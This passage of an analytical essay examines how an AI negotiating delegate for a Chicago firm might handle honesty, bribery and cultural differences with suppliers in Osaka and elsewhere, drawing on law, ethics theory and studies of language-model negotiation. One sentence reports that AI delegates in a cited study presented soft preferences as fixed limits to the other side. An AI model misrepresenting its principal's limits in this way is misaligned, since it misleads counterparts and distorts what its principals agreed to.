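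Custom can become legally binding. The United States, Japan and China have all joined the UN convention on international sales of goods, which normally governs a sale between businesses in two member countries unless they exclude it. Article 9 binds the parties to usages they have agreed on and to practices they have established between themselves. It also binds them to usages that are widely known and regularly observed in their trade, if they knew or ought to have known of them. Suppose the Osaka supplier has shipped every order from the Chicago buyer for three years without first confirming it. If the delegate sends an order for 10,000 valves just to see how the supplier reacts, the buyer may be bound to buy them, even if the delegate didn't know about the practice.

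Anti-bribery law makes little allowance for local custom. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids bribing foreign officials, who can include employees of state-owned companies. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 also covers private business, and requires courts to disregard local custom unless the country's written law permits or requires the conduct. China also prohibits bribing the other side's employees to win business. Chinese respondents' greater tolerance of gifts in exchange for information therefore does not show that such gifts are legal in China.

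### Local norms within universal limits

If custom can decide what counts as an order but can't excuse a bribe, some principle should separate the two cases. The American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed one, integrative social contracts theory, in 1994 and developed it in *Ties That Bind* (1999).

They ask what rules people would agree on if they had to do business but did not know which community they would belong to. These people know that general moral theories leave many business questions open, and that economies differ because people have organised them differently. They want some ethical rules, since trade would be very risky without any, but they would not accept one detailed code for everybody. Donaldson and Dunfee argue that they would agree on four points:

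1. A community, such as an industry, a company or a country, may set ethical norms for its own members. Donaldson and Dunfee call this room for choice "moral free space".
2. Such a norm binds members only if they consent to it, which requires that they can object to it or leave.
3. No local norm binds anyone if it conflicts with a hypernorm, a principle so basic that it applies to every community.
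4. If acceptable norms of two communities conflict, rules of priority decide between them. One is that a community's norm should not prevail where it does significant harm to outsiders, and another favours the norm of the wider community.

Under their definition, a local norm exists only if most members of the community approve of following it and most of them do follow it. Establishing a local norm about bluffing therefore requires both a survey of approval and a count of how many people bluff.

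They list eleven kinds of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, including the laws of many countries, the teachings of major religions, and the standards of international business organisations. A principle supported by two or more kinds is presumed to be a hypernorm, but others can rebut that presumption.

### A gift and a bluff

Before the Mid-Autumn Festival, the Chicago firm sends the owner of the Wenzhou factory a $40 box of mooncakes. The gift falls within the community's moral free space because such gifts are customary, the owner can decline it, he has no employer to betray, and nobody asks for anything in return.

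Suppose the firm instead gives his sales clerk a $2,000 watch, and she sends the firm the factory's cost sheet. The survey of Canadians and Chinese doesn't establish that this is Chinese custom, because an average slightly below the middle of the scale doesn't show that most respondents approved, and it can't show what they do. The owner belongs to the same business community as the clerk and has not consented to her selling his secrets. There is also plenty of evidence for a hypernorm against bribery, including the laws of many countries and the UN Convention against Corruption, which nearly every country has joined.

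People also judge bribes differently depending on who pays them. *Is individual bribery or organizational bribery more intolerable in China* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found differences between Chinese and Americans that partly reflected how far participants blamed the payer's own character. Many gifts fall between mooncakes and the watch, such as an expensive dinner for a manager at a state-owned company. A delegate should refer such a gift to the manager in Chicago. If it has the authority, it can return the favour it owes for a rushed order without asking, because that is an open exchange between two companies.

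Bluffs need to be sorted in the same way. A delegate that opens at $7 when the firm would pay $10 makes a low offer without saying anything false. Canadians and Chinese accept high or low opening demands to a similar degree, so the delegate may make such an offer, though it may lose some goodwill. In the lease negotiations, tenants rated landlords as less honest the more often the landlords exaggerated their demands or pretended to be in no hurry.

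The invented quotation of $9 is harder to defend, even if every buyer in Chicago's industry invents quotations. In 1968 the American businessman Albert Carr compared business with poker, where players accept bluffing by sitting down at the table. Sellers who know the custom may give less weight to what buyers tell them. But the sales manager in Osaka never consented to it, and she is harmed if she believes the delegate and cuts her price. Donaldson and Dunfee's rule about harm to outsiders leads to the same result.

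The theory does not settle whether a delegate that can go to $10 may write "We can't go above $9". The statement is false, but many negotiators expect such statements, and under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers they ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The delegate rarely needs to resolve this, because it can write "Our offer is $9", which is true and keeps the limit confidential.

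### Are the limits universal?

Critics object that hypernorms are hard to identify. Nearly everyone agrees that deception is wrong, but that principle is too general to decide whether "We can't go above $9" is a deception. People no longer agree on the principle once it is specific enough to decide the case. The test is also lenient, since it requires only two of eleven kinds of evidence. For centuries, the subordination of women would have passed, because the laws of many countries and the teachings of several religions supported it.

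Donaldson and Dunfee reply that the evidence creates only a presumption, and that they deliberately offer no complete list because people's understanding of these principles can improve. This answer is good enough for a firm that has to act before philosophers agree, but it works better for the invented quotation than for the statement about $9. A delegate's developers should therefore limit universal rules to the clear cases and not cite the theory in support of the rest.

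The other main objection is that hypernorms may just be Western views. Western countries have greatly influenced the organisations and media whose statements count as evidence for them. The thought experiment also involves individuals who choose their communities and can leave them, unlike people bound by family or guanxi.

The legal comparison is a partial answer. On paper, Article 500 demands more honesty from negotiators than English common law does, so a rule against false information is hardly a Western imposition on China. Chinese lawmakers did borrow much from European codes, but they chose to keep this rule. In 2006, the business ethicists Hans van Oosterhout, Pursey Heugens and Muel Kaptein argued for a different approach, which derives limits from the practice of contracting itself, a practice that people in Chicago and Osaka already share. A seller who agrees to $9 because of an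 invented quotation has not knowingly agreed to the deal she got. This argument supports a ban on lies and empty promises without appealing to world opinion. It less clearly covers bribes, although the clerk's employer can complain that nobody asked for his agreement.

### Constraints for every counterpart

A fixed minimum is the set of default constraints that a delegate keeps whatever the culture of the parties. AI developers' written rules for their models may already cover part of it. Four constraints have a good case:

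- The delegate states nothing as fact that it knows to be false or has no basis for, including rival quotations, test results and deadlines.
- It makes no promise that the principal has not authorised or does not intend to keep.
- It offers no personal benefit to people on the other side, or to officials, in return for information or agreement.
- It does not threaten anyone's job or reputation to win a concession.

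The evidence for these constraints is uneven. The ban on false facts has the most support, both from contract law in several countries and from the argument about consent. The Chinese professionals accepted false promises less than any other category, and the students in the lease study rated them at only 2.15 out of 7. Attitudes to bribery differ but the laws largely agree, so a delegate that followed what it believed about local attitudes could commit a crime on its principal's behalf. The fourth constraint has the weakest support from surveys, since the Chinese professionals accepted attacks on an opponent's network more readily than misrepresentation. The argument for it is that such threats make an employee suffer personally for a disagreement between two companies. The constraint still allows the delegate to take a genuine complaint about leaking valves to the sales manager's boss.

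A separate ban on insincere negotiations seems unnecessary, because the rule on false statements already forbids the delegate from claiming to be ready to order when the firm is only collecting prices. The delegate can instead say that the firm is collecting prices. How low the opening offer is, and whether to send mooncakes, can vary with the parties and the principal's wishes. Chinese law treats concealment more strictly, so there is reason to check which law applies before the delegate withholds an important fact about the goods.

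These constraints may cost the principal money, as the *PieArena* results on lying suggest, but Pollack reports that Robinson and colleagues found very little evidence of any advantage for students who were willing to use questionable tactics. Restraint may also lead the other side to use fewer of these tactics. In the lease negotiations, tenants who used none still faced about two from the landlord on average, while tenants who used five also faced five. This is only a correlation. Volkema and colleagues cite evidence that direct questions reduce deception, so if the sales manager says that another customer will pay $12, the delegate can ask her whether she has a firm order at that price.

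The manager in Chicago may want to lift a constraint for an important deal. He can waive constraints that protect his own firm, such as confidentiality about its deadline. But the ban on invented quotations protects the sales manager in Osaka, so the Chicago manager's permission is not enough to lift it.

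## How well a country predicts what one negotiator expects

A delegate that keeps the fixed minimum still has to choose how formally to write, how soon to mention price and how much to explain. The simplest way is to choose by country, with one set of habits for Japan and another for the United States, but this works only if expectations are similar within each country and differ between countries.

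### From an average to one person

Suppose researchers ask thousands of American and Japanese managers how much preliminary discussion they want before anyone mentions price, on a scale from 0 to 100. The American average is 45 and the Japanese average is 55 (all figures here are invented). In both countries the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of managers are within 10 points of their country's average. With so many answers, the difference almost certainly isn't due to chance, and a textbook writer could truthfully say that Japanese managers want more preliminary discussion.

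If a delegate relied on this finding to assume that every Japanese manager scores above 50 and every American manager scores below it, it would misjudge 31% of the managers in each country. In about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of one American and one Japanese manager, the American would want more discussion. Knowing the country still helps, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

The overlap depends on how much of the total variation lies between the countries. Each country's average is 5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance between countries is 5², or 25. The variance within each country is 10², or 100. Differences between the countries therefore account for 25/125, or 20%, of the total variance.

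| Share of variation between the two countries | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | People the delegate misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 42% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2% |

### Variation within countries

The best-known data on national values come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed surveys of IBM staff in the 1970s and scored countries on four dimensions. Individualism is the degree to which people act as individuals rather than as members of a group. Power distance is the degree to which they accept inequality of power as normal. Masculinity is the degree to which they value competition and success over care and quality of life. The fourth dimension is uncertainty avoidance.

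*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that had measured these values in 32 countries or groups of countries. Depending on the dimension, only 16% to 21% of the variation was between countries. Individualism had the lowest share, 16.6%, according to the study's news release, *Do people from the same country operate the same at work?* (2016).

These shares are close to the 20% in the example, but they cover all the countries together. Two countries picked at random from such a set would typically be about 0.7 standard deviations apart, so the delegate would misjudge about 36% of people. It would misjudge fewer if the two countries were at opposite ends of the range.

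The true overlap between individuals may be even larger. Taras and colleagues used the averages of whole samples, so a survey of 200 Japanese engineers counted as one figure, which left out any differences among them. In Hofstede's data, country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in people's answers. However, single answers to a questionnaire are noisy, which makes any grouping seem to explain less than it does. The samples in the 558 studies also came from different decades and professions, which added to the variation within countries.

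Occupation often predicted people's work values better than nationality did. Taras and colleagues used just seven occupational categories, such as clerk, professional and middle-level manager, and these accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. Occupation also did better than country on individualism, though worse on masculinity. Age and sex predicted little. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. By the same reasoning, the purchasing manager in Chicago and the sales manager in Osaka may have more in common than one would expect from their nationalities, because they do similar jobs at a similar level.

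All this concerns values, and Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best predictor of other parts of culture, such as language and customs. For example, a Japanese engineer and a Japanese banker may disagree about hierarchy, but both learned the same polite verb forms at school.

### Individualism as a guide to bargaining

A delegate with information about the sales manager's values would also need to know how they affect the way she bargains. In *Lacking pluralism?*, Schoen (2020) searched three decades of quantitative research for findings that link negotiation to Hofstede's dimensions or to those of GLOBE, a later survey of managers in 62 cultures. He could assign 113 findings from 39 publications to a stage of negotiation, and 82 of them involved individualism. Much of what researchers know about culture and negotiation is therefore based on the value that differed least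 between countries in the analysis by Taras and colleagues.

The findings also conflict on some of the behaviour a delegate would most like to predict. Several studies found that negotiators from collectivist cultures, those with low individualism scores, compete harder, which fits the results for Chinese and Qatari students. Several others found that they cooperate more and that individualists are readier to use force and legal pressure. The findings are also split on whether joint problem-solving is linked to collectivist or individualist cultures, and on which negotiators are more likely to reciprocate it.

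Brett and Okumura found that Americans exchanged more information that helps both sides than the Japanese did, but a study of electronic negotiations between companies found more of this exchange in collectivist cultures. The electronic study's conditions are closer to those of an AI delegate, which also negotiates in writing. Schoen suggests that negotiators everywhere may value such information but differ in how they exchange it, some through questions and others through offers.

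The individualism scale may also group together people who have little in common as negotiators. It puts Japan, China and much of Latin America towards the collectivist end, although managers in these places use the early stage of a negotiation for different purposes. Two researchers studying "collectivists" can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, if one studies Japanese negotiators and the other studies Mexican negotiators.

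Schoen counted only statistically significant findings published in English up to 2017. His review therefore leaves out studies in which individualism predicted nothing, and individualism is probably a worse predictor than the review suggests. He advises researchers not to use it to predict competition, problem-solving or the exchange of information that helps both sides. On some other points, the findings didn't conflict. For example, collectivist cultures seem to spend more time on relationships and to make first offers earlier, but each of these conclusions rests on only one or two studies.

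### Strategies that predict joint gains only in the West

A delegate may not be able to ignore values and rely on whatever strategy produces good agreements, because the link between strategy and results may not hold in every culture. Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni (2021), in *Negotiation strategy*, tested how well strategy predicts joint gains in 3,899 negotiations, from 76 samples in 46 papers. Strategy predicted joint gains about equally well whether researchers classified what negotiators said in transcripts or asked them afterwards how they had bargained, and whether they defined strategy as behaviour, such as sharing information, or as motivation, such as concern for the other side's results. But when Brett and colleagues separated the samples by culture, strategy predicted joint gains in the Western samples but not in those from East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East.

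One explanation is that the strategies don't work outside the West. Egyptian pairs who used more words of reasoning reached worse agreements, which gives this some support. If it is right, a delegate may gain nothing by asking a supplier in Cairo about priorities.

It is also possible that negotiators elsewhere create value in ways that the standard measures don't capture. Brett and Crotty point out that negotiation research relies mostly on samples from the United States and Northern Europe, and on Western assumptions. A coder who counts questions and answers will conclude that two Japanese negotiators have shared very little, even if each has learned the other's priorities from a series of offers. Yao and colleagues, for example, found a link between offers and joint gains outside the West only where researchers had counted multi-issue offers separately.

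In research on Indian managers, Indian pairs also did better when they asked and answered more questions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the strategies fail outside the West. "Non-Western" may be too broad a category. If a strategy helped in India and did harm in Egypt, it would appear to do nothing when researchers averaged the two. A result that falls short of statistical significance also doesn't show that the effect is zero.

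Poor measurement seems the more likely explanation for Asia, but we have too little evidence to choose between the explanations for the Middle East. To help decide, researchers could randomly tell some pairs of negotiators in each country to ask about priorities and let the other pairs bargain as they liked. If asking raised joint gains in a country where the usual measures don't predict them, poor measurement would be the explanation there.

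Until someone does this, a firm should be careful about how it evaluates a delegate abroad. A scorecard that gives points for asking many questions would reward a habit whose value researchers have established mainly in the West. The firm could instead check whether the delegate correctly identified what the supplier cared about, by whatever method.

### Negotiators who answer to somebody else

A person's expectations may also change with the situation. A sales manager, for example, may bargain differently when her boss is going to read the messages. Researchers call negotiators accountable when they have to justify the result to the people they represent, who evaluate and reward them for it. American studies had consistently found that accountability made negotiators more competitive. In *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, Gelfand and Realo (1999)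 suspected that it really makes people do whatever they think their own side will approve of.

In one experiment, 102 students at an American university, some white and some Asian American, negotiated the price and terms of an advertisement. Each student believed they represented a "manager", another student they had met a few minutes earlier. Half of the issues allowed logrolling. Negotiators in the high-accountability condition would have to write the manager a one-page justification, and the manager would then decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. In the low-accountability condition, the agreement was confidential, and the negotiator and manager would split the tickets equally. A questionnaire measured how collectivist each student was.

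Under high accountability, the more collectivist pairs were more willing to concede, reported more cooperative behaviour and earned more points. The pattern reversed under low accountability, where the less collectivist pairs cooperated more and earned more. Predicting who would cooperate therefore required knowing both how collectivist the pairs were and whether somebody was going to judge the result.

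Gelfand and Realo then gave 109 students in the United States and Estonia a written scenario and asked how they expected the negotiation to go. Accountability again made the more collectivist students expect more cooperation and the less collectivist ones expect less. The researchers had chosen Estonia because earlier work had found it more collectivist than the United States, but these Estonians were no more collectivist than the Americans. The students' own answers about collectivism helped to predict their expectations, whereas a delegate that relied on Estonia's reputation would have wrongly assumed that the Estonian students were more collectivist.

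The first experiment had only 51 pairs, and the students reported their own cooperative behaviour. Each student experienced only one condition, so the evidence comes from similar people in different situations, not the same person in both. But because accountability was assigned at random, it is reasonable to infer that many of the students would have behaved differently in the other condition.

In *Culture and accountability in negotiation*, Liu, Friedman and Hong repeated the test with Chinese and American participants. They found that accountability made the Chinese participants more concerned for the relationship only when they were negotiating with a member of their own group. The Chicago firm's software is unlikely to count as a group member, so the firm can't assume that a Chinese sales manager will become more accommodating because her boss is watching.

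These results matter to anyone who negotiates through a delegate, because a delegate changes who can see what is said. A negotiation with an AI system normally leaves a complete transcript that both managers' superiors can read, whereas a phone call between the purchasing manager and the sales manager leaves no record unless someone makes one. The transcript may make the sales manager more cautious about hinting that her company could accept a lower price. If the talks get stuck, the delegate could suggest that the two managers speak by phone, since the sales manager might say something on a call that she wouldn't put in writing.

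Accountability also affects how representatives interpret a lack of instructions. Gelfand and Realo describe a 1973 experiment in which representatives were told to cooperate, told to compete, or given no instructions. Those given no instructions bargained much like those told to compete. Other research found that representatives thought the people they represented cared more about winning than the representatives themselves did. A human buyer whose boss asks only for "the lowest price" may therefore bargain harder than the boss would want. Whether language models make the same assumption is an empirical question, but the delegates that Pan and colleagues tested presented soft preferences as fixed limits more often when they could consult a principal.

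### Cooperation in 125 countries

If country predicts so little about an individual, a delegate may do better to start from what most people have in common. The largest test of this is *Homo cooperans* (2026), a study in *Science* with 101,123 participants in 125 countries. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and chose between $100 and $70. If both chose $70, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% chose $70.

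On average, participants guessed that 47% of their compatriots would cooperate, and they guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated, but people expected about 48% to do so. Those who expected others to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves, although this link was much stronger in Finland than in Egypt.

*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), which used about half of the data, reports cooperation rates from 28% in Egypt to 92% in the most cooperative countries. The difference was statistically significant in 63% of country pairs. Yet a majority cooperated in 121 of the 125 countries. Without knowing a participant's country, the best guess is therefore that they cooperated. Knowing the country would change that guess in only four cases, but it would change how confident the guess should be much more often.

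The game was very different from bargaining over valves, because neither participant gained money from the other's cooperation and both were from the same country. Someone who kept the $100 may have been unconcerned about the climate or may have needed the money, so Egypt's low rate doesn't show that Egyptians are difficult business partners. The stakes were also small in practice, because the researchers paid only a tenth of the participants in one randomly chosen country. In Japan they could not pay anyone, so they asked people to imagine the choice.

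Comparisons between countries also depend on the method. An earlier analysis of more than 1,500 cooperation studies found no significant differences between societies. Andre and colleagues attribute this to the studies' different designs, whereas their own participants all faced the same choice. The rates they found for each country match blood donation and vaccination rates fairly well, which suggests that they measured more than attitudes to the climate.

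The study is a reason for a delegate not to treat an unknown supplier as an opponent from the start. It does not cover how the supplier wants to be addressed. Two people who are equally willing to cooperate can still disagree about whether to discuss price on the first day.

### A blunt engineer in Osaka

Suppose the sales manager is on leave, and an engineer at the plant who studied in Texas sends the delegate the next message, "$11.85, four weeks. What exactly is the problem?" A delegate that followed a profile of Japan would reply with thanks, a remark about the long relationship it hopes to build and a hint that the price is difficult. The engineer would have to search the reply for an answer to his question.

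The delegate can treat his country as a first guess and revise it. In the invented survey, 31% of Japanese managers and 69% of American managers were below 50, meaning that they wanted to get to the price quickly. Suppose that 60% of such people would write a message as blunt as the engineer's, but only 10% of the others would. For a Japanese sender, the chance that he wants to get to the price quickly is then

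(0.31 × 0.60) / (0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.10) = 0.73.

| What the delegate knows | Japanese sender | American sender |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 31% | 69% |
| Country and one blunt message | 73% | 93% |
| Country and two blunt messages | 94% | 99% |

The country makes a difference of 38 percentage points before anyone has written, 20 after one message and 5 after two. In reality the second message would add less than this, because a person who was in a hurry when writing the first may still be in a hurry when writing the second. Some people also write bluntly in English because they don't know the polite phrases, and would be glad to receive them. Even so, the delegate can learn more from a few sentences by the engineer than from knowing where he works.

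The engineer's colleagues may have different expectations. If a director who has spent forty years at the company must approve the price, the delegate may have to send a formal quotation for the engineer to pass on, along with a plain answer to his question. The delegate could ask him what his company needs in order to decide.

The country is still a good guide to things that hardly vary within it, such as public holidays, tax rules and what a court will enforce, although a contract may choose another country's law. People in a country also largely share forms of address, even when their values differ. Knowing the country is also useful to a firm that writes to many people at once. If the Chicago firm approached 1,000 Japanese suppliers who resembled the managers in the survey, a long opening would suit about 690 of them and a short one about 310.

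That advantage justifies a choice that is easy to reverse, such as a more formal first message. It doesn't justify raising an offer because "Japanese people refuse indirectly", since the firm can't easily take the money back if the guess is wrong. The guess is also wrong for the same people every time. The engineer doesn't benefit when the delegate is right about 690 other suppliers, and he may find it tiresome, or insulting, to receive another message written for somebody else.

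## How language models negotiate by default, and what changes with the language used

If a firm distrusts country profiles and tells its AI delegate nothing about culture, the delegate will still open, haggle and refuse in a particular way, because the language model behind it has its own defaults. Those defaults may also change with the language used. The firm in Chicago writes to Osaka in English, but if it starts buying from a factory in Busan and has the delegate write in Korean, the delegate may negotiate differently under the same instructions.

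### Where the habits come from

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it English. When the model responds to a proposed price of $12, it starts from how people in that text responded to prices they disliked. A Korean prompt probably makes it draw more on Korean text, which is one reason to expect it to negotiate differently in different languages.

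People then rate the model's answers, usually by comparing two replies to the same request and picking the better one. The developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. If most raters like brisk, cheerful emails, the model will write them even to suppliers who find them irritating.

Several developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. After training, the operator, the company that builds a product on the model, writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The purchasing manager in Chicago then adds his request for the lowest price. The operator and the manager can change the model's earlier habits, but the model keeps those habits on any point they don't address.

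### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is one of these documents. Anthropic wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and to avoid deceptive actions. The January 2026 version asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. It rules out even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome gift. The essay *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes another line about courtesy to AI agents that are not Claude's principals, which would apply if the supplier sent its own AI agent.

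These rules agree with the most important part of the fixed minimum, the ban on stating false facts, but they give much less guidance on manner. A one-line refusal is considerate to an engineer who wants a quick answer but inconsiderate to a director who expected thanks for his quotation. Anthropic deliberately leaves such matters to the model's judgment. In its announcement of the constitution, it explains that rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations and that it keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes matters. But a model learns what counts as considerate largely from its training text and its raters.

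OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by who gave them. It treats most aspects of tone as defaults that an operator or user can change, so a firm could ask for a more formal delegate in Osaka. Without that instruction, the model uses its default tone.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document in training, to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, which are examples a model writes for other models to learn from. A model therefore draws on its training when it negotiates, rather than looking up the document. What it learns this way may carry over better to some languages than to others. Anthropic publishes one constitution for its mainline, general-access models, rather than one for each country, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may not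 always match the document, so finding out how a model treats a supplier in Busan, for example, requires testing it.

### Persian ritual politeness

A rule against white lies is awkward where good manners require people to say things they don't mean. In Iran, *taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people offer, decline and insist, often several times, before doing what both sides expected. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", but the driver expects the money and the passenger should insist on paying.

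*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 short role-plays that native speakers had checked. In 70% of the role-plays, Persian manners call for taarof. In the rest, taarof would be out of place, for example when an employee has brought everyone a traditional drink and refusing it would be hurtful. The researchers described each situation in English, said that it took place in Iran, and had GPT-4 compare the model's reply with the expected behaviour.

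The models replied appropriately 76% to 93% of the time when taarof was out of place, but only 34% to 42% of the time when the situation called for it. When it was called for, native speakers replied appropriately 81.8% of the time. Non-Iranians who had never learned the custom did so 42.3% of the time, about as often as the models.

General politeness did not help much. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of replies from Meta's Llama 3 as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. In the others, the model typically accepted an offer at once or made a request too directly. For example, a valve maker in Isfahan might tell the Chicago firm not to think of paying for the samples. A delegate that thanked him warmly and recorded the samples as free would be polite, but the valve maker might be offended and left unpaid.

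Sadr and colleagues then varied the test in ways that help separate the sources of a model's habits. Putting the scenarios into Persian raised every model's score by between 11 and 33 percentage points. Leaving out the mention of Iran barely affected the three larger models but lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points. A firm using one of the larger models would thus have changed the model's behaviour much more by having it write to an Iranian supplier in Persian than by telling it in English that the supplier was Iranian.

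*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a paper on how to assess models' knowledge of cultures, attributes the poor results to training text mostly in other languages. However, adding Persian text doesn't fully solve the problem. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with additional training on Persian, scored 40.7% with English prompts, no better than the original.

Direct instruction worked better. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on situations that call for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it on pairs of better and worse replies, much as developers do with human ratings, raised the score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. This took only 532 training examples, so such a habit can evidently be changed with little training once somebody has noticed it. However, the test situations came from the same collection as the training ones,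 so the model may not have learned anything about customs elsewhere.

Some of the correct replies were based on bad reasoning. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because, it said, men customarily pay. The custom in that situation applies to everyone, and the researchers had never told GPT-4o that it was playing a man. It replied appropriately to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9% of the time.

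All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The study also tested single replies, although taarof normally takes several turns.

A delegate can often observe taarof without lying. The valve maker expects to read "Please let us pay for the samples", and the offer is honest if the firm is willing to pay. Taarof conflicts with the rule against white lies only when it requires a false statement, such as declining something the firm wants. In that case, the delegate could accept and acknowledge the trouble this causes the other side, which would be honest, though less correct by Isfahan's etiquette.

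### Knowing a custom and acting on it

A model may also have learned about a custom but fail to take it into account when it is relevant. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 3,060 scenarios involving 60 countries. In one, colleagues have to finish a project by the end of April, and a character played by one AI suggests working on 27 April. That is King's Day, a public holiday in the Netherlands, and one team member is Dutch. The model under test plays another colleague, who has to settle the schedule.

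GPT-4o then judged whether the model had identified the problem unprompted, whether it showed knowledge of the relevant custom or value when the other character raised the matter, and whether it completed its task without giving offence. On 450 sample scenarios, GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human annotators more than 88% of the time.

As a participant, GPT-4o knew the custom in 61% of scenarios but noticed the problem unprompted in only 45%. Its successor, GPT-4.1, noticed the problem in 69% and knew the custom in 58%. A model can notice more problems than it knows customs because it sometimes reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues describe models that avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because the flowers are associated with death in China, without knowing that the Dutch also associate them with mourning.

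When the models failed in the end, they had nearly always completed the task but ignored the custom. GPT-4.1, the best of the 14 models, did this in 42% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 50% and one older Llama model in 67%. No model gave up the task to respect the custom in more than 1.3% of scenarios. A delegate with the same tendency would press for the lowest price without first making the introductions that the sales manager in Osaka expected.

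The models were worse on values than on etiquette and dates. GPT-4.1 correctly identified what people in a country care about in 45% of cases, and GPT-4o in 31%. Wu and colleagues had made this as fair a test as they could by choosing survey questions on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed. (All the scenarios were in English, so they leave open whether a model would have noticed more in Dutch.)

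### When people send what the model wrote

The supplier may be using a language model too. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to each write three emails to a boss in their own language. The emails asked for a favour, voiced disagreement or refused a task. Participants wrote the first email without help and could start the other two from AI drafts, one in a low-context style and one in a high-context style.

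The researchers counted expressions such as hedges, apologies and roundabout requests. This measure of "high-context" style is broader than Hall's idea because it includes politeness as well as indirectness. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained significantly more of these expressions. With AI, the emails became more like the draft.

| Change in such expressions per 100 words | With the low-context draft | With the high-context draft |
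|---|---|---|
| Japanese workers | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American workers | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft did not match their usual style. Compared with a draft in their usual style, the shift was 16 times as large for the Japanese and about 9 times as large for the Americans. One American who wrote without help told the boss "we need to stick to our basics and revert changes". Another, who started from a high-context draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider.

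On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who send a draft almost unchanged end up with its style, and those whose own style differed most from it shift the most. Their larger shift therefore doesn't mean that an unfamiliar style is especially persuasive. The experiment does show that very few people corrected the draft's style, even when it differed from their own.

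The effect in ordinary offices is probably smaller. Sakai and colleagues chose the most contrasting drafts they could get, and they analysed only people who had asked for a draft both times, which included 97% of the Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to write in their own words. Writing to a boss also differs from writing to a supplier, who has no authority over the writer.

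To find suitable drafts, the researchers had generated 54 with three models, half from English prompts and half from Japanese ones. The drafts are useful evidence about defaults because nobody had told the models which style to use. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 of the counted expressions per 100 words, and drafts from English prompts averaged 7.8. The difference between models was about as large, with GPT-5.5 averaging 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 10.3. The Chicago firm could therefore sound noticeably more or less deferential to Osaka if it switched to another developer's model, even with the same instructions.

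AI drafts also make it harder to learn from the way a counterpart writes. In the earlier example of the engineer in Osaka, one blunt message raised the chance that he wanted to get to the price quickly from 31% to 73%. Suppose instead that half of all senders pass on an AI draft, and that 40% of such drafts are blunt whoever sends them. A blunt message then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50 from someone in a hurry, and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25 from anyone else. The chance that he is in a hurry becomes

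(0.31 × 0.50) / (0.31 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.25) = 0.47.

So the message is still informative, but much less so, and agents that adapt to a counterpart's style will often be adapting to another model's.

### The same negotiation in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested whether changing the language changes the terms of a deal as well as the wording. They had copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle in English and in Korean over 12 American classified advertisements for things such as bicycles, phones and housing. The buyer and seller each had a private target price. The seller opened at the advertised price, and the two took turns, up to 16 in all, until one accepted or walked away.

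The researchers told a third of the buyers to be cooperative and concede readily, and another third to be headstrong, holding to their target and conceding slowly and only to avoid losing the deal. The remaining buyers got no instructions about their manner. The researchers also told half of the sellers that they needed cash quickly. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 attempted negotiations, of which 430 were usable.

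The negotiators reached agreement in 77.3% of the Korean runs and 52.5% of the English ones, a difference of 24.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.7 to 34.7). Eom and Khandwekar then repeated the whole experiment with a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Buyer's instructions | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
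| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

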